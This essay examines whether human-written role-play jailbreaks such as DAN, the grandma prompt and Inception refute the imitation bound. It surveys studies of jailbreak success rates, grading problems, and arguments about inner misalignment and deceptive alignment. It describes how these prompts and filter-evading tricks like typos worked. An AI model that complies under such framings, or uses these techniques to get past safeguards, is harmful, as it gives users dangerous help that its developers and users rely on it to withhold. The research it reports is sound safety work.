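# Human-written role-play jailbreaks such as DAN as evidence about the imitation bound

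## The imitation bound and the role-play prompts said to test it

The imitation bound is the claim that an AI system that learns by imitating people will do only things that some person could do and would do. Some AI safety researchers think this makes imitation one of the less dangerous ways to build a capable AI system. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a system built this way would very probably not cause human extinction.

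Since December 2022 people have been writing prompts that seem to count against the imitation bound. The best known is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which asks a chatbot in ordinary English to play a character who ignores the rules. For a while it got ChatGPT to give answers it otherwise refused to give. If prose alone can get an imitator of people to do things that people would refuse to do, then the bound looks false, at least in its simplest form. Whether that reading is right depends on how chatbots learn and on what exactly the bound guarantees.

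### From base model to jailbreak

A chatbot such as ChatGPT starts out as a base model, a neural network trained only to predict text. The training program gives the network a passage written by a person, and the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The program then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the word the writer chose becomes a little more probable next time. Developers repeat this step across an enormous body of text. To produce writing, the finished model draws a word according to its probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats the process.

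Cohen and Hutter describe imitation learning in the same terms, with human actions in place of words. An imitation learner learns to act, or to continue text, as the people in its training data did. Those people are called its demonstrators. For a base model, the demonstrators are the people who wrote its training text, including chemists, thriller writers, and people who post abuse on forums. This training teaches the model to refuse requests only to the extent that people in the text refused them.

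Refusal comes mostly from later training. Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it to act as an assistant, and safety training is the part that teaches it to refuse some requests. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), OpenAI trained ChatGPT extensively in what to avoid, from stereotypes to help with crimes. It also paid contractors in Kenya to label toxic material so that the model could learn to detect it. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and the training program makes highly rated replies more probable. This trains the model toward what the developer prefers instead of what some writer wrote.

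A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to answer a request it learned to refuse in safety training. Role-play prompts are human-written jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character or continue a fiction.

A 22-year-old student, who gave The Washington Post only his first name, Walker, created DAN and posted the prompt on Reddit in December 2022. It describes a persona (a character that a language model can voice) who has escaped the usual limits on AI, and it instructs ChatGPT to answer as that persona. When the prompt stopped working, other users rewrote it. By February 2023, a version called DAN 5.0 included a game in which the character lost tokens for every lapse and ceased to exist at zero.

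In the gentler grandma prompt, a user asked Clyde, a chatbot that the messaging service Discord ran on OpenAI's technology, to play a dead grandmother who used to recite at bedtime the steps for making an incendiary weapon. Clyde answered in her voice and named ingredients, according to Kotaku's *People Are Using A 'Grandma Exploit' To Break AI*. The OECD's *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions via 'Grandma Exploit'* (2023) dates the incident to 19 April 2023.

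In another case from Kotaku, a user asked Clyde for a cartoon script in which the heroes make the same substance. Clyde declined, citing its rules on violence and illegal activity. The user then specified that the characters would discourage others from copying them, and this small change seems to have been enough to get Clyde to comply, though the information requested was the same.

### The simple argument for the bound

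The bound has an ability half, that an imitation learner will not gain abilities its demonstrators lacked, and a conduct half, that it will not use its abilities in ways they would not. Either half could fail alone. A system might plan far better than any person and still behave decently, or it might have modest abilities and behave as no person would. Any version of the bound also needs a reference human, the person or group whose behaviour sets the limits.

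An early forum post, *Just Imitate Humans?*, gives an example of what proponents had in mind. The plan was to put a group of cooperative people in a house with a computer, show them pictures, videos and other files, record what they typed in response, and train a system to reproduce their behaviour. Many fast copies of that system might do useful work, perhaps enough to prevent anyone from building a more dangerous AI. Commenters worried that people are not reliably safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, so a faithful copy of them would not be either.

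In *AI Magazine* in November 2025, Cohen and Hutter argued that an advanced imitation learner will very likely neither take control of humanity nor let it die out. They reason that training pushes such a system towards behaviour that nobody can tell apart from a person's. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would accept human extinction. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person on both counts, and easy to tell apart from one. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts otherwise must carefully justify every step.

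The premise about ability has historical support, since no one has ever ruled everyone. The premise about conduct has much less, because for the same reason no one has observed what a person would do with that much power. The conclusion covers only extinction, and a critic who treats a chatbot's weapon recipe as a refutation is widening the claim to cover anything a decent person would refuse to do. People may well hope for that from an imitator, but the simple argument does not establish it.

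Cohen and Hutter devote most of their paper to answering six arguments that an imitator would become dangerous anyway. Most of these arguments involve a goal-seeking subroutine inside the system taking over its behaviour. Only one involves fiction, and they reply that human authors cannot write a plan that would take over the real world.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, raised the challenge that bears most directly on the ability half. He argues that "achieve this as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "achieve this as a human would", so a learner that favours simple explanations might settle on the superhuman rule. Cohen and Hutter respond that the learner has to account for all of its data. No person in the data began a task by seizing control of the world to make sure the task succeeded, and a rule that says people act as humans do except in a few special contexts is complicated.

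This answer is strong for a learner that weighs hypotheses carefully but weaker for one that learns in jumps. A participant in the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?* suggested that a neural network might learn to plan before it learns the limits of human planning, and be dangerous in the interval.

The appeal of the human range also motivated *Cognitive Emulation*, a proposal by the AI safety company Conjecture to build "predictably boundable" systems that reason and fail as people do. Conjecture meant to build them from parts that engineers understand, and contrasted them with large, opaque models like GPT.

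### What Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved

The simple argument relies on the assumption that an advanced imitator imitates well. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed an imitator and proved results about the mistakes it makes, including while it is still learning.

Their imitator starts with a list of hypotheses about the demonstrator. Each hypothesis gives a probability for every action in every situation and has a prior weight, the share of belief it receives before any data. The imitator updates these weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the demonstrator's actions. It then shortlists each hypothesis whose current weight is at least alpha times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it, where alpha is a small number the designer chooses. A smaller alpha makes the shortlist longer and the imitator more cautious.

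The imitator acts cautiously by giving each action the lowest probability that any shortlisted hypothesis assigns to it. Where the hypotheses disagree, these minimums add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose with the remaining probability.

Suppose the demonstrator can either grant or refuse a request, and the shortlist contains two hypotheses. The demonstrator refuses 99 times in 100 under the first and 60 times in 100 under the second. The imitator will refuse with probability 0.60, grant with probability 0.01, and ask with the remaining probability of 0.39. If either hypothesis is true, the imitator acting alone grants the request no more often than the demonstrator would.

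Cohen and colleagues tried the design on a toy problem in which a travel agent picks restaurants for three clients, who quit if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million hypotheses. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or roughly 4% of the times a client wanted a recommendation, and no client quit.

The general results have the same shape. Asking grows rarer with time, though it need never stop altogether. With probability at least 1 − alpha/w, where w is the prior weight of the true demonstrator, the truth stays on the shortlist for ever. The last theorem, which the paper labels "Preserving Unlikeliness", is the formal counterpart of the imitation bound. Let p be the probability that some bad event happens within t steps if the demonstrator acts throughout, let |A| be the number of available actions,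 and let

S = t² × |A| × (24/w + 12) / alpha³.

Then the probability that the event happens under the imitator, with the truth on the shortlist throughout, is at most

S / [ ln(S/(27p)) − 3 ln ln(1 + S^(1/3)/(3p^(1/3))) ]³.

As p falls towards zero, so does this ceiling. It falls very slowly, because p enters only through logarithms.

An example shows how slowly. With a single step, two actions, an alpha of 0.01 and a prior weight of 0.1, S is 2 × 252 × 1,000,000, or 504 million. A ceiling on a probability is useful only if it is below 1, which here requires the expression in square brackets to exceed the cube root of S, about 796. That happens only when p is below about 2 × 10^-346, which is roughly the probability that a fair coin lands heads 1,150 times in a row.

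Even then, the ceiling does not cover the case where the true demonstrator drops off the shortlist, which may happen with a probability of up to 10% at these values. Cutting alpha to 0.001 reduces that maximum probability to 1% but lowers the threshold for p to about 10^-3456. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an initial period of pure observation could raise the weight on the true demonstrator. But even with that weight close to 1 and alpha back at 0.01, the threshold is still near 10^-181.

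So the theorem shows that the less likely the demonstrator is to do something, the lower the upper limit on how likely the imitator is to do it, but it doesn't give a usable number. The figures may be large more because of the proof than because of the imitator, which did well in the toy problem. The three researchers did not know whether a better proof would lower them.

### The conditions, and what chat models lack

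The theorem holds only under certain conditions, and chat models fit them badly.

- The true demonstrator must be among the hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic in many settings. A chat model keeps no explicit list of hypotheses, and its demonstrators are a crowd of authors, so nobody can check the condition for it.
- The imitator must be able to go on asking the demonstrator. Chat models lack this outright. A model that meets a strange prompt has to produce something, and none of the people it learned from is on hand to take over. A refusal does not count as asking, because it is just another reply that the model has chosen itself.
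- Alpha must be well below the prior weight of the true demonstrator. The researchers can offer no general method for estimating that weight. Chat models have no such parameter and take no cautious minimum across rival hypotheses.
- The setting must be "fair", which means that an action has the same effects whoever chose it. A chat service could meet this condition, provided that users cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote a given reply.

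Training creates a further mismatch. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that leading language models are reinforcement learners. A penalty keeps them close to a base model that purely predicts. None of them works like the imitator that asks for help, which nobody yet knows how to approximate efficiently enough for practical use.

An ordinary predictor in an unfamiliar situation has too little data to rule out everything its demonstrators would never do, so it must assign such acts some probability. Reinforcement learning can then find those acts and make them more likely. Cohen and colleagues tested this with Mixtral, an openly available base model, playing a teacher that was rewarded when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The trained teacher moved towards saying nothing, because silence tended to produce an empty reply,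 which reliably earned a middling score.

In one version, the trained model could diverge from the base model by a total of 10 nats, about enough to make a one-in-22,000 behaviour routine. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations goes like that. No jailbreak was involved, and the result was dull rather than dangerous, but it showed that a model can stay statistically close to a model of people and still behave in ways people don't.

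### Human text and machine-found text

A defender of the bound therefore cannot cite the theorem as proof that the bound covers chat models. They can still make the simple argument that we should expect a good imitator to act like a person in the kinds of situation that human writing has prepared it for. That wording lets them narrow the claim when some jailbreaks succeed.

*Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, 2023) describes jailbreaks very different from DAN. A program searches for a suffix, a string of mostly meaningless characters, that gets a chat model to answer a forbidden request. People don't write such strings, and the training text contains almost nothing about how a person responds to them. The model therefore has little human conduct to copy, so its failure is weak evidence about imitation. A defender of the imitation bound can exclude these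 strings by limiting the claim to humanlike input.

Role-play prompts test that fallback. People wrote DAN and the grandma story in plain sentences and in common forms of human writing, such as a game with rules or a bedtime story. Their success rates (the share of forbidden questions that a model answers under a given prompt) have changed as users revised the prompts and, Walker and others suspected, as OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they exploited. Ability is hardly in dispute in the grandma case, since people had known how to make the substance for decades. The dispute is about conduct, namely whether an imitation learner has left the human range when a chat model plays the grandmother and recites the recipe in response to text that a human wrote.

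## How often models have complied with DAN, grandma and similar prompts

In 2023, role-play prompts worked on almost every chat model that researchers tried. Today they still work on some models but not others. The published success rates can overstate how well the prompts worked, because the early tests included many questions that most people would answer, and some graders counted useless replies as successes.

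### The prompts of 2022 and 2023

Getahun (2023) reported in *Breaking ChatGPT* that Walker tested DAN for about an hour and a half before posting it. While playing DAN, ChatGPT insisted it could access human thoughts and discussed the "context" of Hitler's atrocities. Know Your Meme, a website about internet culture, dates the first DAN guide to 15 December 2022 but credits a different Reddit user.

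Others soon posted their own versions. Gorrell's *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt* dates DAN 5.0, the version with the token game, to 4 February 2023. As proof that it worked, the prompt's creator offered a claim that the Earth looks purple from space and a sentence endorsing violence and discrimination. The endorsement plainly broke OpenAI's rules, but neither statement would help anyone commit a crime.

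Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, tried four versions of DAN that spring, 200 times each. DAN 5.0 succeeded 93 times, DAN 7.0 196 times, DAN 8.6 197 times and DAN 9.0 all 200 times. They think DAN 5.0 did worse because OpenAI had begun to block it, so it may have been much more effective when it was new.

The grandma story followed in April. According to the OECD record of the incident, Clyde also gave users instructions for making methamphetamine and malware. The trick seems to have been less reliable on ChatGPT. Gizmodo Australia quoted a user who couldn't get it to work there at first and said the solution was to add "enough abstraction". In one version that circulated, the user asked for a film script in which a grandmother recites the source code of malware to her grandson at bedtime.

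These accounts come from people who shared conversations that had worked. They leave out the failed attempts, so they can't provide a success rate.

Another prompt from that spring told the chatbot to play an evil confidant. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, reported that the prompt got ChatGPT's original model to explain how to pick a lock, but worked only occasionally on GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released.

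Later prompts were often more elaborate. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Some introduce two characters, one who replies normally and another who always says the opposite. Others place the request in a fictional world. The family closest to the original DAN stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI kept countering it.

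### Success rates in 2023

Shen and colleagues also measured how well these prompts worked. They grouped the prompts by similar wording and kept the 11 groups with at least nine prompts. From each group they took five: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two at random. Many of these, though not all, are role-play prompts. When they mapped prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks were close to ordinary requests about games, players and stories.

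The researchers had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 scenarios that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. They asked every question five times with each of 55 prompts, for a total of 107,250 samples. A reply counted as a success only if it answered the question. For example, if the question was how to build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), a reply that only explained what a botnet is counted as a failure.

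The table gives the success rates for the six models they tested, averaged over the 13 scenarios.

| Model | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak prompt | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |

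Most of these prompts were written for ChatGPT, but the best of them worked on every model. Dolly answered most questions even without a jailbreak. Its developers had not used reinforcement learning from human feedback, so it had few refusals for a jailbreak to overcome. Vicuna's developers hadn't used that method either, but they had trained it on replies from a model that had undergone it, so it learned some of that model's refusals.

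Although GPT-3.5 had safety training, it answered 41% of forbidden questions when asked without a jailbreak. OpenAI's policy prohibited many uses that the model had hardly learned to refuse. For example, it answered 97% of the questions about political lobbying and 78% of those asking for a legal opinion.

Those two scenarios also had the highest jailbreak success rates across the six models, at 85.5% for political lobbying and 79.4% for legal opinion. Answering in either scenario breaks a company's policy, but it is no sign that a model has left the range of human behavior, because it hardly breaks a human norm. Campaign workers routinely write emails aimed at particular groups of voters, and people give their friends opinions on legal disputes.

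GPT-3.5 answered fewer than 15% of the direct questions in six of the 13 scenarios: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud and invasion of privacy. Across those six, the average share it answered rose from about 9% without a jailbreak to about 60% with one. Across the other seven, easier scenarios, it rose only from 69% to 76%. The overall average therefore understates how much the prompts increased compliance with the requests that a decent person would be most likely to refuse.

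Liu and colleagues found a similar jump with GPT-4. It answered none of 25 direct requests for help with illegal activities, but 1,358 of 1,950 (70%) that used a jailbreak. Their 78 jailbreak prompts relied heavily on pretence, and those that asked the model to play a character succeeded 87.4% of the time. That figure includes two scenarios, political campaigning and government decision-making, in which ChatGPT refused nothing. Without them, it is about 83%.

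Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 was harder to jailbreak than GPT-3.5, especially on hateful or violent content, where the number of successes fell by 38%. Shen and colleagues found the same average success rate for both models. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different prompts and questions, and the success rate depends heavily on what researchers ask.

Playing a character didn't always make a model more compliant. GPT-3.5 readily wrote campaign emails when asked directly, but declined under one prompt because the character it was playing existed only to satisfy men's desires. The character also affected tone. More than 22% of replies were toxic under a family of prompts that demanded swearing in every sentence, compared with 0.01% under the family closest to the original DAN.

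The prompts largely stopped working on GPT-3.5 with the November 2023 version. Shen and colleagues found an average success rate of 68.5% for the March version, 67.1% for June and 10.3% for November. On the November version, about 71% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time.

GPT-3.5 still answered about 42% of the questions when asked directly, so it had not become stricter about the questions themselves. The researchers also attached some of the failed jailbreak prompts to harmless questions, such as what one plus one is, and the November version refused those too. They suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak prompts.

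If so, the defence was easy to get around. Random typos in 10% of the words raised the highest success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. The November results therefore suggest that OpenAI had found a way to recognise familiar prompts, which is much narrower than teaching a model to refuse harmful requests inside any story.

### What counts as a success

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers often exaggerate how well jailbreaks work, partly because some of the test questions are flawed. For example, the set that Shen and colleagues used includes a question about whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms", with no symptoms listed.

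Grading is a bigger problem, because many researchers had counted any reply that didn't refuse as a success. Souly and colleagues give the example of a reply that opens with a villain's laugh and an eager offer to help, but contains nothing useful. Shen and colleagues used a stricter rule, but they still marked each reply as a success or a failure, without rating how good the answer was.

StrongREJECT, a test built by Souly and colleagues, has 313 questions that the major companies' models refuse and to which someone with internet access could find a good answer within an hour. A refusal scores 0. Any other reply is rated from 0 to 1 on how specific it is and on how convincing it is, and its score is the average of the two.

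Five people rated 1,361 replies to check the scoring. A simple search for refusal phrases overrated the replies by an average of 0.48 on the same scale, while the StrongREJECT grader overrated them by 0.01.

With this grader, they tried 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. Most scored poorly. The best ones used a second language model to rewrite the request or argue for it, unlike prompts such as DAN, which users simply paste in. But an attacker picking the most effective jailbreak for each question would have scored at least 0.95 on all three models.

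Jailbreaks also seemed to make the answers worse. Souly and colleagues tried them on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, so any drop in score had to come from worse answers rather than refusals. They also gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions wrapped in the same jailbreaks. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to worsen the answers most.

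The measured success rate of a fictional prompt can vary widely with the choice of grader. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested a template of nested science-fiction stories on three small open models in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. The template's success rate was 66% when graded by a search for refusal phrases, 37% when graded by a language model applying the StrongREJECT criteria, and zero when graded by a third grader trained on human preferences.

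The 37% still reflects a real effect of the template. By the same criteria, Llama 2 and Qwen3 complied with none of the 50 requests when asked plainly, but with 30% and 50% of them, respectively, when the requests were placed inside the template. Vicuna's rate rose only from 24% to 32%.

How much a useless answer matters depends on which half of the imitation bound is at issue. A person who agrees to help with a crime but gives bad directions has still agreed to help, so a poor answer can count as evidence about conduct. Incoherent text is much harder to interpret as agreement, but a grader that searches only for refusal phrases will still count it as compliance.

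Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a prompt will work at least once. If a prompt has a 1% chance of working each time, the chance that it works at least once in 90 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, 100 times each, with no jailbreak. Under the StrongREJECT criteria, the model complied at least once with half of the requests. A screenshot of a chatbot complying with the grandma prompt therefore shows that the model can comply, but not how often it does.

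### Whether the prompts still work

The leading chatbots were still vulnerable to fictional framing in 2025. That April, the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, described a jailbreak called Inception in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). The user asks a chatbot to imagine a scenario, then a second scenario inside it in which the AI has no safety limits.

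Almost the same wording worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's chatbot. The warning gives no success rates and describes the jailbreak as low severity on its own. Several of the companies changed their services in response. DeepSeek replied that this was a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture.

Three years after Walker's post, DAN-style prompts still got past some models most of the time. *Olmo 3* (2025) compared the language model of that name with several others on harmful requests combined with DAN-style templates. Refusal scores ranged from 15.6 to 100 out of 100, so at least one model refused every request.

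The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) found a similar gap using 96 jailbreak prompts, written for the study from a published collection of tactics. The prompts succeeded 66.7% of the time on DeepSeek-V3-0324 and never on OpenAI's o3. They were not copies of DAN, but the results suggest that the choice of model can matter more than the choice of prompt.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that its experts found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests, for every system they tested. One system took them 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while another released six months later took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Other recent systems were still vulnerable to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find.

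AISI found almost no correlation between a model's ability and its resistance to attack, and concluded that resistance depends mainly on how much effort a company puts into defending the model. AISI's universal jailbreaks also got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. A skilled attacker can evidently avoid the loss of quality that Souly and colleagues measured.

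Companies have concentrated their effort on a few dangers. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Most requests made with DAN and grandma prompts fall outside biology, so the long times reported for biological requests may overstate how well models resist these prompts.

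Experts could still jailbreak OpenAI's models in 2026. The Decoder reported in May that AISI took six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every harmful cybersecurity request in its test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. According to the security company Penligent, AISI also found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the release of GPT-5.6. These reports don't specify whether the attacks used role-play, so they are evidence that models remain vulnerable but not that role-play still works.

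OpenAI has moved from testing with fixed prompts to testing with simulated attackers that probe the model and change tactics over a conversation. In the tests reported in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than GPT-5.3 Instant, although OpenAI called the result provisional because it was still revising the test. A model's score against such attackers does not measure how it would respond to the 2023 version of DAN.

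An old, unmodified DAN prompt would probably fail on today's best-defended chatbots, but it still works on some models that anyone can download. The grandma story is harder to judge because the evidence is a few conversations from April 2023. The Inception jailbreak succeeded two years later, which suggests that blocking one story did not stop people from finding others.

### Resistance from the model and from separate filters

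A chatbot may withhold a harmful answer because the model refuses or because a separate filter blocks it. A filter is a program that checks the user's message, the model's reply or both, and blocks what it classes as harmful. The difference matters for the imitation bound because a model that writes a harmful recipe has complied, even if a filter stops the user from seeing it. A jailbreak's success rate can therefore be lower for the whole service than for the model inside it.

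Filters did little to stop jailbreaks in 2023. Shen and colleagues added three of them to GPT-3.5 and found that they cut the average success rate of jailbreaks by 9, 3 and 2 percentage points. OpenAI's filter, the best of the three, cut the success rate of the most effective prompt by 43 points.

Companies have since strengthened both kinds of defence. AISI attributes the recent progress to new safety training methods, monitoring programs such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and faster repair of known weaknesses. Some monitors cover only one category of request, so the model has to handle the rest without them.

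Users of an open model can switch off its filters, so any remaining resistance to jailbreaks has to come from the model itself. AISI notes that even trained refusals are easy to remove.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, without its filters, gave acceptable replies to 93.4% of difficult requests about violent crime and 95.7% of those about non-violent crime. The figure for sexual content was lower, at 80.6%, and OpenAI added a separate safeguard to keep graphic material from reaching users. The requests were drawn from ordinary use and were not jailbreaks, so the results show how well the model refuses when nobody is deliberately trying to persuade it to comply.

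OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it credited new safety training methods. At least part of the improvement is therefore in the model itself.

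## The view that compliance departs from human norms

Most people would not give a stranger a weapon recipe just because the stranger asked for it as a bedtime story. A chat model that does so seems to lack a rule that people follow. Some critics conclude that chat models learned a narrower rule in place of the human rule against helping with serious harm, and that the two rules usually give the same answers.

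Andréoletti (2026) makes this argument in *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a 16 February post on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss the risks of AI. Andréoletti argues against "alignment by default", the idea that AI systems will pick up human values fairly easily because those values appear throughout their training text.

### The argument in steps

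Andréoletti considers only plainly harmful requests, such as asking for a nerve agent recipe or help hacking a hospital. This excludes requests for the lobbying emails and legal opinions that raised jailbreak success rates in 2023.

1. The rule "don't help users do things that will foreseeably cause serious harm" is simple. It is common in human writing, and companies have spent years training models to follow it.
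2. A person who holds this rule recognises a harmful request however someone words it.
3. Chat models often fail to apply the rule. They refuse a plain request, then answer the same request inside a DAN prompt, in another language or in the past tense.
4. The models must therefore have learned something narrower than the human rule.

Andréoletti also tries to rule out other explanations. The developers did not teach the wrong rule, because nobody rating replies would have marked a nerve agent recipe as good. They also had reason to prevent jailbreaks, which can damage a company's reputation and attract regulators. And the models can recognise that such requests are bad, because they were trained on so much human writing. This last claim is important to the argument because a model that failed to recognise the harm might have learned the right rule and misapplied it.

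Andréoletti attributes jailbreaks to inner misalignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want in training while following a different objective internally. The post specifically describes jailbreaks as goal misgeneralisation, which, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), can happen when a proxy goal produces much the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not in new environments.

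*Institutional AI* (2026) recounts the classic example from the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agents learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. In a similar maze game, agents that had always found cheese in the upper right corner later navigated skilfully to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. Language models make such mistakes too. Gopher, which had learned to ask for missing values before working out a sum, asked a question even when it had every value.

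By analogy, a chat model may learn to refuse requests that resemble the harmful ones in its safety training. It might then refuse a blunt request for a weapon recipe but comply when asked for the recipe as a grandmother's bedtime story, because that request doesn't resemble them.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) supports this account. Safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals, and the model learns to refuse in response to the linguistic cues in those requests. Some of the cues are harmless, so the model also refuses innocent requests that contain them. A model that refuses innocent requests and answers dangerous ones is responding to something other than harm. In a study quoted by Simon Willison, a software developer, changing the style of a related attack while keeping its meaning cut its success rate from 61% to 10%.

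The first step of the argument is weaker than it looks. A rule that can be stated in one line of English may still be hard for a neural network to learn, because applying it requires predicting what the user will do with the answer. The rule "Refuse anything that looks like these examples" may be much easier to learn. If so, the failure is less surprising than Andréoletti suggests, though the model has still learned the wrong rule.

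The third step is also less true than it was, since at least one model has refused every DAN-style request in a published test. Andréoletti anticipates this and says solving jailbreaks after years of trial and error would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy. That is a fair reply to the optimists, but the refusals still mean that a model that learns from human text need not comply with DAN.

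There is a more worrying explanation for the same behaviour. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (2025) suggests that a jailbroken model may have learned its safety goals imperfectly, so that other goals, such as following instructions, easily override them. Alternatively, it may be deceptively aligned, behaving safely only while it believes someone is monitoring it. Andréoletti's argument requires only imperfect learning. A model's response to a DAN prompt could not show which explanation is correct, because the prompt instructs the model to act as if its usual limits were gone.

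### Why people might resist better

The second step is a claim about people, which the philosopher Millière (2025) defends at length in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*. Millière argues that the most effective jailbreaks exploit conflicts between the norms that companies train into their models, mainly helpfulness and harmlessness. The grandma prompt gives the model a grieving user to comfort and makes the harm seem remote. The model then follows whichever tendency the wording activates more strongly.

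People face similar conflicts and often react by instinct, but they can also stop and work out which obligation matters more. Millière gives the example of an employee whose supposed colleague urgently asks for access to a sensitive system. The employee can think through the consequences of refusing and look for a safer way to help.

Millière argues that ordinary safety training does not give a model this ability. Training it to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions will usually make it refuse requests for missile-making instructions too, but will not prepare it for an unfamiliar framing. Companies therefore have to patch jailbreaks as people discover them. The grandma prompt had stopped working on ChatGPT by the time Millière wrote, and new prompts had replaced it.

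Millière gives two reasons to doubt that the model complies simply because it fails to detect the absurdity of the grandmother story. Some successful prompts are quite plausible, such as a student's request for help rehearsing one side of a debate on an offensive question. And a model asked directly whether grandmothers recite weapon recipes at bedtime can answer that this is unusual.

He also tested DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It complied with the grandma prompt and two others, so reasoning at length was not enough to make it refuse. He is more hopeful about deliberative alignment, in which OpenAI trains a model to reason about its safety rules before replying. OpenAI's o1, which had this training, still failed to stop 28% of attacks in a test that used the most effective jailbreaks.

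If deliberative alignment works, better training can narrow the gap between models and people. Some later models resist jailbreaks more strongly, which fits that prediction, although companies changed many other things as well.

Millière's evidence about people comes from research on moral judgement and fraud, and he reports no experiment that put the same requests to people and models. He finds it hard to imagine a person falling for these prompts, which is surely right about the grandma story but less obvious for the student's debate. He accepts that con artists fool people, especially those who are hurried, stressed or overworked. Since a chat model is never tired, he thinks it reasonable to expect more of it.

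### Extending the argument to imitation

Andréoletti does not discuss the imitation bound, so applying the argument to it is an inference. The inference is plausible because the case for imitation relies on an assumption that inner misalignment would undermine.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) states the assumption informally. An imitation learner aims to imitate its mentor, so we should expect it to "mostly only act in the way the mentor would". *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly attributes safety benefits to imitation because the system would be trying only to produce outputs from safe humans. Both papers base their expectation about behaviour on the aim of the training, which a system with inner misalignment has failed to acquire.

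An imitator could therefore match people closely wherever its training text is plentiful and still follow a different rule from theirs. Cohen and Hutter's answer to Krueger, that a learner must account for all of its data, gives limited protection against this, because a narrow rule and the human rule may fit the data equally well. In that case, the outcome depends on which rule is easier to learn.

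Maier, Maier and David (2025) make a more general argument that leads to a similar worry. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, they argue that training never quite produces a model that satisfies its stated objective, whatever the learning method, because models cannot represent every solution, data are limited, and the training process does not find the best solution available. Imitation learners should have such errors too, but these errors need not be dangerous. An imperfect imitator might merely write clumsier prose than its demonstrators, which would not threaten the conduct half of the bound.

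Role-play prompts are a better test of the inference than most of the other tricks Andréoletti lists. A person has to decode a Base64 request, which looks like a jumble of letters and digits, before deciding whether to help, so a defender of the bound can exclude such requests along with machine-found suffixes. With DAN or the grandma story, a human reader understands every word and can see what the user wants. An imitator that has learned how people respond to dangerous requests should be able to use that knowledge here.

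Role-play prompts ask the model to be somebody else, so its compliance can be explained as good acting. The success of encoded requests is harder to explain this way because they involve no character, but people can't easily read them, which makes comparison with human behavior difficult. Past-tense requests are readable and involve no character. However, a question about how people used to make something also looks like a history question, which many decent people would answer, so a model that answers it may not be departing from human norms.

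### The misuse objection

In 2023 a LessWrong writer objected that these jailbreaks are often called misalignment. A user who gets a chatbot to explain bomb-making wants the explanation and has worked to get it, while the model isn't pursuing a contrary goal. The writer called this misuse and pointed out that we don't expect kitchen equipment to refuse a bad user. Even people fall short of that standard, because con artists and salespeople regularly talk them into acting against their values.

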